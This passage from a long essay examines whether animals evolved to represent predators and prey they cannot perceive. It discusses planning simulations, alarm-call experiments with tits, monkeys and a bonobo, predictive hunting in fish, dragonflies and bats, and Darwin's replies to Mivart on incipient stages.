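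The simulated predator is closer to the case we're interested in. It doesn't plan, but when the prey goes behind an obstacle, it keeps a rough distribution of where the prey might be and heads for a position drawn from it. Comparing this predator with one that forgot its prey as soon as it lost sight of it would show more directly whether representing the absent animal is useful.

### From water to land

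The simulations were part of a larger hypothesis about vertebrate evolution. Vertebrates began moving onto land around 380 million years ago, and Mugan and MacIver argue that this let them see about 100 times farther. They calculate that an eye 20 millimetres across could see a black disk 30 centimetres wide from about 7.5 metres away in coastal water, and from about 800 metres away through air in daylight. If a predator approached at 10 metres a second, the animal would have 0.75 seconds of warning in the water and 80 seconds in air. In exceptionally clear water the eye could see the disk from about 52 metres away, so it would see only about 15 times farther in air.

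Extra time is useful for planning only if there is something to plan about. Mugan and MacIver argue that land also provided patches of vegetation and uneven ground, which could hide or reveal an animal depending on where it moved. Being able to see far across this patchy cover would have favoured planning, whereas fish in murky water needed fast reactions. They note that the Mauthner cells behind the startle response of fish disappear from the vertebrate line after amphibians, perhaps because reactions at close range became less important.

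They compared their grids with real habitats using lacunarity, a measure of how uneven the gaps in a landscape are when seen from above. Planning outperformed habit in the grids they classed as land, but not in those resembling sparse seagrass or coral reefs. They say the landscapes where planning did best resemble savannas.

Real habitats match the simulations less closely than this suggests. Planning beat habit where the logarithm of average lacunarity was roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and none of the nine land habitats in Mugan and MacIver's reference table is in that range. The closest are two kinds of meadow, at 0.63 and 0.56. Three aerial images of the Okavango Delta in Botswana fit fairly well, at 0.66, 0.72 and 1.00. Modern coral reefs score between 0.23 and 0.41, a range that includes mixed rangeland, at 0.26. So the simulations support a link between planning and certain patchy landscapes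 much better than they support a general difference between land and water.

Some living animals don't fit the pattern neatly either. Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, live in water and have unusually complex cognition. Reptiles have been able to see far on land for as long as mammals and birds have, yet there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that cephalopods might benefit from planning at close quarters, when they use their changeable skin to hide from predators or deceive rivals. They consider several explanations for reptiles, including a lack of research and a low posture that stops them from seeing over grass, but favour the idea that planning is too demanding for a cold-blooded animal with a small brain.

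Mugan and MacIver also think planning probably first evolved in less urgent situations than a visual chase. An early mammal that navigated by smell might have planned a route round a predator's den or towards an insect nest, then turned the route into a habit. If so, some of the first absent things that animals represented may have been stationary. A representation of a den could remain useful for days, but one of a moving predator might be useless within seconds.

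MacIver made a bolder claim about the same transition in an earlier piece, *Why Did Consciousness Evolve, and How Can We Modify It, Pt. III* (2011). He argues that consciousness began to evolve when long-distance vision on land opened a gap between perception and action, because animals could then consciously plan. He also considers whether memory or communication could have opened the gap instead. Both work well for stationary goals such as berry bushes, he says, but a hunter can't kill a particular antelope from memory because the antelope moves.

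The simulations measure survival, not experience, so they don't establish that planning explains consciousness. The simulated prey plans but presumably feels nothing. Showing why planning is useful therefore doesn't explain why it should be conscious in animals. It also leaves open whether consciousness depends on planning, since an animal might feel fear without comparing possible futures.

### What does it cost?

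Mugan and MacIver gave the planning prey several advantages that a real animal wouldn't have. It had a perfect map of the obstacles and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. The predator didn't plan, because simulating two planners would have taken too much computing power. Mugan and MacIver defend the perfect map as a way to isolate the effect of planning, since simulating a prey that had to learn its map would have required many arbitrary assumptions about learning. That's reasonable, but the experiment therefore reveals little about how planning would perform with a poor map or a mistaken model of the predator.

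The prey also wasn't penalised for planning. It lost 1 point for each move, 25 for hitting an obstacle and 100 for getting caught, and gained 1,000 for reaching safety. Simulating states didn't affect its score, even though a trial in the cluttered worlds took about two hours of computer time. The prey didn't lose time in the game either, because the predator waited while the prey planned.

Time keeps passing while a real animal plans. A mouse that heard a rustle and gained 0.23 seconds would lose all of it if it then spent half a second comparing routes. The time that a full tree search needs grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, while looking up a habit takes the same time however long the sequence of actions is. Searching every branch to a depth of fourteen moves, the minimum needed to cross the grid, would involve about 268 million states (4¹⁴). Mugan and MacIver say that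 their algorithm is not biologically feasible, and they treat its performance as an upper bound that animals might approach with more efficient methods, such as planning a few subgoals and leaving the details to habit.

Later work in the same line of research limited planning time. *Of Mice and Machines* and an earlier paper study real mice trying to reach water while a robot chases them and fires puffs of air at them.

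In the arena that *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) describes, the robot begins hidden from the mouse, among obstacles placed to encourage strategic escapes. The earlier paper, *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (2022), compares the mice with planning algorithms and sets the maximum planning time from the mouse's speed and the size of a cell. This limit accounts for the delay from planning, but not for the energy a brain would need to do the same work.

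The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Mugan and MacIver report that, among animals heavier than a kilogram, warm-blooded ones have brains 10 to 40 times as large relative to their bodies as cold-blooded ones. Warmth also speeds up the brain and senses. Swordfish, which heat their eyes and brains, can distinguish about 5 flashes a second at 10°C and more than 40 at 20°C. Only around 30 of about 30,000 species of bony fish have a heating mechanism, probably because water carries heat away quickly. A mammal may therefore be able to use planning that would be too slow or take too much energy for a lizard in the same grassland.

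Planning takes the most computation and time. A mouse needs much less computation to remember which end of a log a stoat went to, and it can do this before it has to run.

### Could representation save effort?

In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, the philosopher Armin Schulz argues that representation can be more efficient overall than reflex, although he accepts that it tends to be slower and to demand more attention. His reason is that a reflexive animal may need many separate connections between what it perceives and what it does.

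Suppose a bird can detect a snake by any of four signs, and needs a different response in each of four situations. A purely reflexive bird needs 16 connections, one for each combination of sign and situation. If all four signs instead activate a single internal snake state, the bird needs only eight connections, four into the state and four out of it. In general, m signs and n situations require mn connections without the shared state and m + n with it. Both arrangements need four connections when there are two of each, but with ten of each, the shared state reduces the number from 100 to 20.

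Schulz thinks this kind of simplification lets an animal adapt more easily when its environment changes, since it has fewer connections to alter, and make better use of its neural resources. An animal that also represents its goals may be able to calculate what to do instead of looking it up in a table of responses, much as the planning prey plans its moves instead of storing 50,000 of them. As evidence that simpler cognition goes with simpler wiring, Schulz (2018) points out that the human brain prunes unnecessary connections as it matures in childhood and puberty.

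Schulz's explanation differs from Sterelny's, although Schulz credits him with the observation about redundant reflexes. On Schulz's account, representation evolved mainly because it let animals do the same things more efficiently, rather than do new things. He expects it to be an advantage where the right response depends on many different perceptions, where the animal can compute that response fairly easily, and where conditions often change. His main example is an ape deciding which coalition to join, which it can do without hurrying. Choosing where to feed when there are snakes about would fit these conditions better than dodging a hawk.

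A shared snake state would reduce the number of connections needed even if every snake were in plain view, so his argument doesn't depend on absence. But once a sound or a smell can activate the same state as the sight of a snake, the bird can also use that state when no snake is visible. Representing absent snakes could then require few extra connections.

Bill Skaggs, commenting on Schulz's article, described a case where an internal state does seem to be useful because it tracks something absent. Many organisms, including plants and bacteria, have internal chemical clocks that track the time of day. Skaggs argued that these clocks are useful because light is an unreliable signal, since things like clouds or burrows can block it, and not because the clocks simplify a set of reflexes. Schulz replied that an organism responding to its clock may just be perceiving its own internal state, in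 which case he'd call the response reflexive. On the working definition used here, the clock would count as a representation, since it carries information about daylight that the senses aren't currently supplying. So part of their disagreement comes from Schulz's narrower use of "representation".

A more serious difficulty is that counting connections doesn't measure the resources an animal needs. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a reflexive animal doesn't consult a stored table of responses, so it's unclear how the resources its reflexes use compare with those needed to store and manipulate representations. Eight connections plus the machinery to maintain a snake state might use more energy than sixteen simple reflexes. The review also questions whether fewer neural connections necessarily mean greater efficiency, because performance could fall as well, and notes that Schulz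 doesn't discuss whether the ability is heritable.

Schulz allows that representation may have benefits besides efficiency, so his explanation is compatible with the one based on hidden predators. But the two lead us to expect representation in different circumstances. If it evolved to save effort, we should find it where an animal needs the same few responses to many different signs, even when nothing is hidden. If it evolved because hidden animals matter, we should find it where the best action depends on the location or kind of an unseen animal, as with the stoat behind the log.

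## Do living animals represent predators and prey they cannot perceive?

Japanese tits face something like the stoat problem when incubating eggs. A snake can enter the nest and eat the parent as well as the eggs, so the bird should leave before the snake arrives. Crows and martens can't get into a nestbox, and a bird that flew out might show them where the nest was. In *Assessment of predation risk through referential communication in incubating birds* (2015), Suzuki played alarm calls to females sitting on their eggs. They left immediately on hearing the snake call, and all of them then gazed at the ground. On hearing the general alarm call, which tits use for crows, martens and various other predators, they looked out of the entrance, and most of them stayed inside.

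So the females responded appropriately to predators they couldn't see, and the best response depended on the predator. But a fixed response to each call would also explain this. It would help to know how a tit responds to something ambiguous after hearing the call.

### A stick that moves like a snake

Suzuki needed an object that a tit would mistake for a snake only if the bird was already expecting one, because a tit that sees a real snake responds to it with or without a call. He used a wooden stick, which he moved with thin string.

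He attracted each tit by playing calls from a speaker, then moved the stick while the calls continued. Some birds heard the snake call and others heard the general alarm. A third group heard the recruitment call, which tits use to bring mates or flock members together when no predator is around.

| Call | Movement of the stick | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Snake alarm | Snakelike, along a tree trunk | Approached |
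| Snake alarm | Snakelike, on the ground | Approached |
| General alarm | Snakelike, on the trunk or the ground | Little or none |
| Recruitment | Snakelike, along a tree trunk | Little or none |
| Snake alarm | Swinging on a low shrub | Little or none |

The birds inspected the stick only when they heard the snake call and the stick moved like a snake. Alarm alone does not explain this, because the general alarm call did not make them inspect it. Nor did the snake call make them curious about anything that moved, since they did not approach the swinging stick.

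Suzuki concluded that the call evokes a search image, a temporary readiness to notice one kind of thing because attention is tuned to its distinguishing features. Someone looking for a red umbrella in a crowded cloakroom will find it sooner than someone just looking round, although the same light reaches their eyes. Suzuki points out in *Animal linguistics* (2021) that snakes are hard to see against bark, branches and soil, so a bird that knows what to look for should do better than one that only scans in a fixed way.

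The results also fit an explanation based on prior odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a snake being close by start at 1:1000, and that a tit approaches a moving object once the odds that it is a snake reach 1:1. Suppose also that the snake call multiplies the odds by 200 and snakelike movement multiplies them by 10. Together they raise the odds to 2:1, and the bird approaches. Movement alone raises them only to 1:100. If a swinging movement divides the odds by 10, the snake call and a swinging stick together give 1:50. Tits also use the general alarm call for other predators, so it doesn't make a snake more likely, and the odds remain too low for the bird to approach even when the movement is snakelike.

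The calculation doesn't require a picture of a snake, only a state that the snake call changes and the general alarm doesn't.

### Does the call only change where the birds look?

Alan Bond, who had studied visual search in blue jays, liked the hypothesis but thought a chain of innate responses could explain the results without the bird needing to expect a snake. In his account, the snake call makes a bird look down, so it is more likely to notice a stick on the ground. Something about the stick, perhaps just its winding movement, then triggers the approach that tits make when they mob a snake. A bird that hears the general alarm looks elsewhere and misses the stick. The swinging stick has no effect because it doesn't wind.

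Suzuki replied that the general alarm call makes tits move their heads from side to side. This helps them notice something on a tree trunk, whereas looking down helps them notice something on the ground. So if the calls worked only by directing the birds' gaze, the general alarm should have done at least as well as the snake call when the stick was on the trunk. But tits approached the stick more when they heard the snake call, whether the stick was on the trunk or on the ground.

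This convincingly answers the part of Bond's objection that concerns gaze. Bond also suggested that winding movement triggers mobbing, and Suzuki replied that a bird with such a trigger would approach the stick whatever call it had heard. But the trigger could depend on the call. If hearing the snake call made a bird approach anything long that winds for the next minute or so, the bird would produce every result in the table.

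It's unclear whether a switched response is an alternative to the search image or a more modest description of it. A search image makes a bird better at noticing snakes, whereas a switched response changes what the bird does about the things it sees without changing its perception. An approach to the stick could be a sign of either. Suzuki's reply makes this harder to settle, because he argued that the tits could readily detect the stick from about 3 metres away regardless of the call, which would mean the call didn't determine whether they saw it. He might say, correctly, that seeing something move is different from recognising it as a possible snake, but the experiment didn't measure recognition separately from approach.

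Bond proposed a more demanding experiment with a realistic model, perhaps a jointed toy snake painted like a rat snake, that tits would mob even in silence. Each bird would go through four kinds of trial:

1. The model appears without a call.
2. The model appears with the snake call.
3. The snake call precedes something that violates the expectation, such as a different species of snake.
4. The snake call precedes nothing at all.

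If the call evokes a search image, birds should respond most strongly in the second kind of trial, followed by the first, third and fourth. Bond would measure how soon they responded, which way they faced, how close they came and how long they persisted. His most important prediction was that birds that had heard the call would still respond to a model lacking some of a snake's features, while birds that had not would be much less likely to.

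Suzuki rejected the design because a mental image is, by definition, retrieved without seeing the real object, and using a realistic snake would confuse retrieving the image with seeing the object. He also thought trials without a call would be impractical because wild tits are usually busy feeding or singing and don't come close enough to see the stick.

The second difficulty is real, but the first seems less important. A bird that finds a realistic snake sooner after a warning has benefited from it in the way that would matter to natural selection. Bond's design would also record when the birds first respond, which is closer to what a search image is supposed to improve. But it might not distinguish a bird that expects a snake from one with a lower threshold for approaching snakelike things, because both would respond sooner and to a less realistic model.

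A better way to separate them might be to test whether the state is decoupled in Sterelny's sense. Suppose the birds learned that snakes were coming from one hedge. If a single snake state produces leaving the nest, searching the ground and approaching a stick, all three responses should change together. No one seems to have tried this with tits.

Whichever account is right, the response is specific to snakes. General jumpiness would explain why a mouse flees sooner after a rustle, but not why a tit approaches a stick moving like a snake after a snake alarm call and ignores it after a different alarm call.

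### Other birds, monkeys and apes

Coal tits live in the same mountain forests as Japanese tits and listen to their alarms. Kyoto University's *How do birds understand 'foreign' calls?* describes how Suzuki repeated the stick experiment with coal tits in 2020. The birds approached the stick when they heard the Japanese tit's snake call and the stick moved like a snake, but not when they heard other calls or when the stick rocked.

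The two species' calls sound very different, so coal tits are less likely to have been born with a response to the snake call. Other birds learn to associate unfamiliar sounds with threats, and Suzuki thinks coal tits probably do too, though he says this needs more investigation. If they do, the behaviour is harder to explain as an innate chain. But a learned association could still connect the call directly to a response, and testing for that requires a different kind of conditioning experiment.

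In all these trials, the calls were still playing when the stick moved, so the state might have lasted no longer than the sound. In that case, the measure R from Marstaller and colleagues would be zero. An older experiment with Diana monkeys, a West African species, is more informative about this. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* (Lahiff, Clay and colleagues, 2025) describes how Klaus Zuberbühler, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played the monkeys two sounds five minutes apart. The second was always a predator's sound, such as a leopard's growl.

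Monkeys that had already heard a leopard growl gave fewer alarm calls when they heard another. They also gave fewer if the first sound had been a male monkey's leopard alarm, although this sounds nothing like a growl. But if the first sound had been an eagle alarm, they called strongly at the growl. So the monkeys had retained something specific to leopards for five minutes after the alarm stopped. They may have expected a leopard to be nearby. Or a monkey that has just answered a leopard alarm with its own leopard alarms may be less inclined to repeat them. Even then, its internal state would carry information about the kind of predator, but that state might affect only its calling.

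Some evidence from wild bonobos also suggests that a warning prepares an animal for what it is about to see. Lahiff and colleagues report that fewer bonobos startled at a model viper if they had first heard other bonobos' alarm calls. This is close to the benefit we calculated for the mouse and the rustle, although startling less often isn't the same as responding sooner.

Sato and colleagues (2022) used eye-tracking and found that chimpanzees looked more at videos of snakes during alarm calls, but not during screams, food calls or silence. Lahiff and colleagues object that the trials weren't independent, because the experimenters repeated the same combinations of sounds and videos. They also point out that the snake was on the screen during the call, so the call may have drawn attention to the most relevant thing in view without bringing a snake to mind beforehand.

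Their own experiment avoids the second problem because the animal never sees a snake after the call. They worked with Kanzi, a bonobo who had spent four decades using lexigrams, which are visual symbols that stand for words. He heard a recorded call and then chose one of three lexigrams on a touchscreen. For alarm calls, one of the three was "scare" or "snake", and the other two were unrelated, such as "balloon", "key" or "tickle". He got no reward or other feedback for his choices, so the experiment itself couldn't train him to give particular answers.

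Kanzi correctly chose "scare" in 46 of 48 trials and "snake" in 29 of 48, compared with about 16 expected from guessing in each case. He was faster with "scare". He did equally well with calls from bonobos he knew and from wild ones he had never met. With the calls that bonobos make around food, he chose "food" in 13 trials and "surprise", his lexigram for happy events, in 7. Longer sequences of food calls and photographs of food in place of the lexigram didn't raise his score significantly above chance.

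Lahiff and colleagues conclude that alarm calls evoke representations of both the caller's fear and an object. The evidence for the fear seems good, but the evidence for the object is much weaker. The researchers deliberately excluded unrelated lexigrams for things that Kanzi found frightening, and "scare" and "snake" never appeared together, so when "snake" was on the screen, it was the only frightening option. A bonobo that heard the call, felt alarmed and picked whatever best matched that feeling would choose "snake" too. Also, only one of the 48 alarm calls was definitely a response to a snake, though up to 17 more may have been. Other calls were responses to things like fireworks, thunder and aeroplanes, and it would be odd for a call about a firework to evoke a snake specifically.

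A better test would have Kanzi hear calls that bonobos definitely gave to snakes, then choose between "snake" and another frightening thing. It would still test only one animal, with a very unusual upbringing. Lahiff and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that a single case can show what a bonobo is capable of. That's fair, but decades of practice with symbols may have helped create the capability, so Kanzi's results don't tell us whether wild bonobos use it to avoid snakes.

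### Chasing prey in plain view

Experiments on hunting animals provide more precise measurements, though usually of a less demanding ability, because in most of them the animal can see its prey throughout. Prediction is useful because the prey moves while the hunter processes what it saw and carries out its own movement.

Larval zebrafish are a good place to start because their brains have only about 100,000 neurons. They hunt paramecia, which are swimming single-celled organisms, by moving in short bursts with pauses in between. In *Elements of a stochastic 3D prediction engine in larval zebrafish prey capture*, Bolton, Haesemeyer and colleagues (2019) filmed 46 larvae from above and the side, and calculated how each burst depended on the prey's position and movement just before it.

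A typical burst lasts 0.176 seconds. From the fish's point of view, the prey moved sideways at an average of 29 degrees a second, or about 5 degrees during a burst. A fish that aimed at the prey's current position would keep swimming towards a place the prey had left. The larvae corrected for this by turning further if the prey was moving away from their line of sight, and less if it was moving towards it.

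The size of the correction is the best evidence that they were predicting. If a fish aims at the prey's future position, we'd expect

turn = a × (position + velocity × duration of burst)

where a is how strongly the fish turns for each degree of angle. The fish should then respond to 5 degrees of expected movement about as strongly as to 5 degrees of actual displacement. Bolton and colleagues found that this was approximately true. They also simulated virtual fish chasing the paramecia from 225 recorded hunts, and found that taking velocity into account was essential for hunting effectively without wasting energy. This rules out the simpler rule of reacting only to where the prey is now.

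But if we multiply out the brackets, we get

turn = a × position + (a × duration of burst) × velocity

This describes a reflex with two inputs, which doesn't have to represent a future position. The equations are identical, so measuring the turns can't tell us whether the fish uses this reflex or predicts where the prey will be. Bolton and colleagues therefore call the fish's model of the world "implicit". Unlike a fish with only the reflex, a fish with an explicit estimate of where the prey was going could also use that estimate for something else, such as deciding whether to give up.

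They also found that simulated hunts using the same strategy were faster with random variation in the bursts than without it. The variation was greatest when the prey was far from where the fish wanted it, which is when precision mattered least.

Adult rainbow trout give stronger evidence of prediction. In *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024) projected a small dark circle onto a screen at the surface of a flow tank, and the trout chased it and tried to swallow it. The circle moved in a straight line, then abruptly changed direction when the fish was close. The trout came within 1.5 centimetres of it in about 92% of 112 trials. Strikes at real prey from further away are more likely to miss than succeed.

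A trout takes about 42 milliseconds to respond to what it sees. A target moving at half a metre a second travels 2.1 centimetres in that time, so a trout that aimed perfectly at where it saw the target could still miss by that much.

The usual explanation for how animals intercept things is proportional navigation. The hunter turns at a rate proportional to how fast the direction to its prey is changing, and the constant of proportionality is called the gain. This rule doesn't require any prediction. Martin and colleagues simulated it from the starting positions in their trials, with the 42-millisecond delay. With a low gain, the simulated fish responded too weakly when the target turned. A high gain made it turn too far, because each correction was out of date by the time it took effect. No gain matched the performance of the real fish.

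They then tried a version that extrapolates the changing direction to the present moment, and it did better but still missed by significantly more than the trout did. The model that worked best starts from another simple rule, which is to turn towards the prey:

turning rate = k × (direction of prey − direction the fish is facing)

In the version without prediction, both directions are 42 milliseconds old. In the successful version, the fish estimates what both directions are now. It extrapolates the target's motion in a straight line and uses a forward model to work out where its own recent movements have taken it. This simulated fish missed by distances that did not differ significantly from those of real fish. It also performed best when it predicted about 42 milliseconds ahead, as we'd expect if the prediction serves to cancel the delay.

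This rules out more than the zebrafish experiment does, but it still depends on which alternatives Martin and colleagues tested. They noticed that proportional navigation would fit if the gain were high just after the target turned and then fell steadily. They attribute the falling gain to prediction. A sceptic could say that trout respond strongly to a surprise and then calm down, but that explanation is less satisfying because it has to assume the pattern that the predictive model produces on its own. Martin and colleagues also inferred the forward model from behaviour. They suggest that it is in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that predicts the sensory effects of an animal's own movements, but they didn't record from it.

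The target was visible throughout, and the trout could not have foreseen its turn. The trout predicted only that the circle would continue as before for another twenty-fifth of a second.

Several other animals make short predictions like this. Martin and colleagues mention that salamanders shooting their tongues at flies and archerfish spitting at prey above the water both aim at where the target will be. Once the tongue or water is in motion, the animal can't use feedback to correct its course.

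Dragonflies also predict how their own turns will shift the image of their prey. A dragonfly keeps its prey in the sharpest part of its vision by turning its head while its body manoeuvres. In *Internal models direct dragonfly interception steering*, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015) tracked heads and bodies separately during chases and found that the head compensates for the body's rotation predictively. If the dragonfly corrected only after the image slipped, its head would lag behind. The researchers concluded that internal models of the dragonfly's own body and of the prey's motion control most of the steering, while vision handles the prey's unexpected movements. This rules out purely reactive steering, but again the prey remains in view.

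### When the target disappears

A bat that hunts by echolocation receives information only when an echo returns. Between echoes, it briefly cannot perceive even an insect in open air. The bat could point its head at wherever the last echo came from, but it would then always be a little behind a moving insect.

Angeles Salles, Clarice Diebold and Cynthia Moss (2020) tested this in *Echolocating bats accumulate information from acoustic snapshots to predict auditory object motion*. They measured where big brown bats pointed their heads, and therefore their sonar beams, as a target crossed in front of them. They compared these movements with mathematical models of tracking with and without prediction, and found that the bats combined information from several echoes to anticipate where the target would be. The bats kept following the target's position even when an obstacle hid it for part of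 its path. When the target unexpectedly changed speed, they called more often, which gave them more frequent information.

This is the clearest case here of a hunter representing prey it can't perceive, because part of the target's path is hidden. While the obstacle blocks the echoes, the bat senses nothing new about the target, yet the direction of its head stays related to the target's position. If the target could have been moving at different speeds, R is above zero.

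Even if the bat's head just kept turning at the same speed, which wouldn't require much of a model, that speed would carry information about a hidden target and guide the bat's behaviour, which is all the working definition requires. The representation would be very limited, good for a short gap and a steady target. A bat would need something more like the cat's expectation about the mouse behind the curtain to work out where an insect would emerge after several seconds, or after a bend in its path.

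### What does a full internal model add?

People can do much more than extrapolate a path. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) had 510 people play games in which a "blob monster" moved around a landscape of hexagons. The monster always headed for one kind of thing, either blue trees, red ground or a robot.

In the first experiment, 150 people tried to predict a monster's next move. They could learn which moves it usually made, or work out what it wanted and what it would do to get it. The landscape changed from game to game but the monster's preference did not, so knowing what it wanted would remain useful in new landscapes. People relied mostly on the monster's goal. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the average weight on the goal strategy was 0.87 out of 1.

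In the second experiment, 80 people controlled the robot and collected coins while avoiding the monster. They knew that the monster only wanted trees but would eat the robot if their paths crossed. They could head for an area with many coins or one with few, and the monster's route to the trees sometimes went through the area with many. They had to commit to four moves at a time, and the monster made six.

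Wise and colleagues compared three planners, all using the same kind of tree search as Mugan and MacIver's prey. The first ignored the monster and always went for the most coins. The second assumed that the monster moved at random, so it stayed away from the rich area even when this was unnecessary. The third simulated the monster pursuing its goal, and entered the rich area only when the monster was unlikely to pass through it. People behaved most like the third. The first failed where the rich area was dangerous, and the second failed where it was safe.

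This shows an advantage that general alertness couldn't provide. An animal that can predict where a predator is going can use good feeding places while the predator is busy elsewhere, whereas one that is merely wary avoids those places whenever a predator is around.

It doesn't show that people searched through a tree of possible futures, however. Someone who imagined a line from the monster to the nearest trees and kept away from it would do much the same. This would still involve predicting the monster's route from its goal, but not comparing long sequences of moves. The model of how people worked out the monster's preferences is also less impressive than it sounds. It beat its competitors, but its adjusted R² was only 0.09, which means that it explained less than a tenth of the variation in people's ratings after a correction for its complexity. (This R² is a standard measure of fit and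 has nothing to do with R.)

In the third experiment, with 280 people, some monsters moved partly at random, and people spent less time in the rich area when facing them. Having to work out the monster's preference themselves made no significant difference, and neither did the number of moves they had to plan at a time. So a full model was most useful when the predator was predictable, as we'd expect given that the simulated prey planned badly once it lost sight of its pursuer.

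The players could see the monster, so the absent thing was its future path. They were also adults who understood the instructions and risked only losing a game. Experiments like this can show what a detailed internal model is good for, but not whether a mouse has one.

### How detailed did the representations have to be?

Different experiments provide evidence for different states among the four that an alarm call might produce, and most of these states needed surprisingly little detail.

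| Animal | What it couldn't perceive | State with the best support | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese tit, coal tit | A snake, while the alarm was still sounding | Expecting a kind of predator | Something that moves like a snake |
| Diana monkey | A predator, five minutes after an alarm | Expecting a kind of predator | Leopard or eagle |
| Kanzi | Whatever had alarmed the caller | Heightened readiness, perhaps more | Frightening or not |
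| Larval zebrafish | Where visible prey would be in 0.18 seconds | None of the four | Position and velocity |
| Trout | How visible prey had moved in the last 0.042 seconds | None of the four | Position, velocity and the fish's own movement |
| Dragonfly | How its own turn would shift visible prey | None of the four | The prey's motion and its own |
| Big brown bat | A target behind an obstacle | Tracking a hidden object | Recent direction and speed |
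| Humans | The future path of a visible threat | Simulating alternatives | Its goal, its speed and a map |

The zebrafish, trout and dragonflies don't fit any of the four states because their prey was never out of sight. A mechanism that predicts the next few hundredths of a second could be the starting point for one that keeps predicting after the prey has disappeared, but these animals are not evidence that one evolved from the other.

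Tits may not need an object as detailed as the stick. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Communication about predators through mental imagery in a wild bird* (Suzuki, 2015), they approached artificial movements on the ground more readily when they heard the snake call. If the state behind this behaviour is just "snake" or "no snake", it can carry at most one bit about what is nearby.

A tit's representation of a snake may nevertheless be detailed. Somebody with a perfect memory of a friend's face may still turn to look at a stranger with the same coat and walk. The experiments show how poor a match is enough to make a bird come closer, and Suzuki acknowledges that it's unclear in how much detail tits retrieve the features of a real snake. The birds might still be able to tell a stick from a snake up close.

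None of these experiments measured how many offspring the animals left. The fish experiments come closest, because prediction clearly affected whether simulated hunters reached their prey, but the trout were chasing projected circles, which they couldn't eat. The evidence for birds is weaker. When *Do warning calls boost survival of signal recipients?* appeared in 2013, no study had shown that hearing a warning call improves an animal's chance of survival, although many theoretical models assumed that it does. Even if it does, the benefit could come entirely from leaving the nest promptly, which a fixed response could achieve. To find out whether expecting a snake adds any benefit, someone would have to compare tits that flee equally fast but differ in how soon they recognise a half-hidden snake, and count the chicks that survive.

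## Could a vague representation have been worth having?

A tit can get by with a snake state that distinguishes little more than "snake" from "no snake". But tits today also have sharp eyes, good memories and responses that suit the state. The first animals with any such state presumably had a much worse one, and the main objection to the evolutionary argument concerns them.

Suppose a rustle left some early mammal with a faint, brief inkling that something was nearby. Natural selection has no foresight, so it couldn't have preserved the inkling for the sake of distant descendants that would keep track of a stoat behind a log. The inkling had to help the animal that had it, or at least do it no harm. Yet it seems too vague to tell the animal where to run and too often wrong to be worth acting on. An animal that ignored it would have wasted energy producing it, and one that acted on it would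 have kept abandoning food because of predators that weren't there. So perhaps representing absent things is useful only once an animal does it well, in which case selection can't explain how any animal came to do it well.

### Mivart and Darwin

This is a special case of an objection that the zoologist St George Mivart raised against natural selection in 1871. Darwin quotes it in *Origin of Species*, where natural selection is said to be "incompetent to account for the incipient stages of useful structures". A whale benefits from straining its food through plates of baleen, but the first trace of baleen would have strained nothing. An adult flatfish has both eyes on the same side of its head, but it's hard to see what a fish would gain from an eye that had moved only slightly. Darwin took the objection seriously. His list of changes to the sixth edition, which Darwin Online's *Darwin's Origin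 of species, sixth edition (1872)* reproduces, describes a new chapter that deals largely with incipient stages.

In his replies, Darwin mostly tried to show that the early stages were more useful than Mivart supposed. In a drought, a giraffe that could reach an inch or two higher than the others would often survive when they didn't. For baleen, Darwin described a series of living birds. The shoveller duck sifts water through a comb of 188 fine plates on each side of its upper beak. The common duck has about 50 coarser ones and still sifts with them, while the common goose has about 27, which are little more than knobs, and uses them only to crop grass. Darwin wanted to show that a series of steps, each useful to its owner, was "not incredible", and he didn't claim that whales had ancestors with duck-like beaks.

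Mivart had argued that an insect's first slight variations would go in every direction, and so would never add up to a likeness of a leaf. Darwin replied that selection would keep the variations that increased the likeness, but he accepted that "some rude resemblance is necessary for the first start". Selection can improve a poor resemblance only if it already fools some birds.

Mivart thought selection could clearly preserve small improvements in how well predators hunt or prey escape, provided that the first small changes had some effect and that no accompanying disadvantage cancelled it out. Those are reasonable conditions to apply to a crude representation.

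### Half an eye

The eye is the standard answer to Mivart's kind of objection. In 1994, Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger described a sequence of small changes that turns a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye with a lens, with each change sharpening the image. Assuming that some length, width or protein density changes by only 0.005% in a generation, the whole sequence takes fewer than 400,000 generations. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this was a theoretical model, though people sometimes call it a simulation.

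Very poor eyes are also useful to living animals. The larvae of one marine worm have what *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation* calls a two-pixel eye, which they can use to steer towards or away from light. According to *The Evolution of Visual Roles*, an eye with slightly more receptors lets an animal find its way around much more efficiently, even though its resolution is still very low.

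Nilsson (2009) argues in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* that selection favours taking in information only if the animal uses it to control its behaviour or physiology. The simplest sense therefore links one piece of information to one response, and evolution adds further tasks one at a time. On his account, the earliest ancestors of eyes monitored how bright the surroundings were and didn't form even blurred pictures of predators. If the same is true of representation, the first one might have been a single state that one cue switched on and that altered one response, rather than a blurred version of a plan.

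The parallel may fail, however. Nilsson and Pelger could measure how sharp the image was at each step, and it's fairly safe to assume that a sharper image is more useful. Nobody has an equivalent measure for representations. R isn't equivalent, because an animal can have more information without acting any better.

Another difference is that an eye's image is continually updated by new light. A blurred shape on the retina normally comes from something in front of the animal, and it changes when that thing moves. A representation of an absent stoat can persist long after the stoat has left. The difference is serious for a long-lasting representation, but much less so for one that fades a few seconds after a rustle.

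A memory also needs more parts than a light-sensitive patch does. Something has to set the state, hold it and respond to it, and none of these functions is useful without the others. Nilsson makes a similar point about the senses, which are useful only when combined with some response. But the difficulty is greater for a memory because it has to last after the cue has gone. The eye therefore shows that something very crude can be useful, but it does not show that a crude representation was useful.

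### Imprecise, unspecific, unreliable

"Vague" can mean several things. A representation is imprecise if it indicates only roughly where the stoat is, unspecific if it indicates only that something dangerous is nearby, and unreliable if it is often wrong. These faults cause different problems, and a representation can have any one of them without the others.

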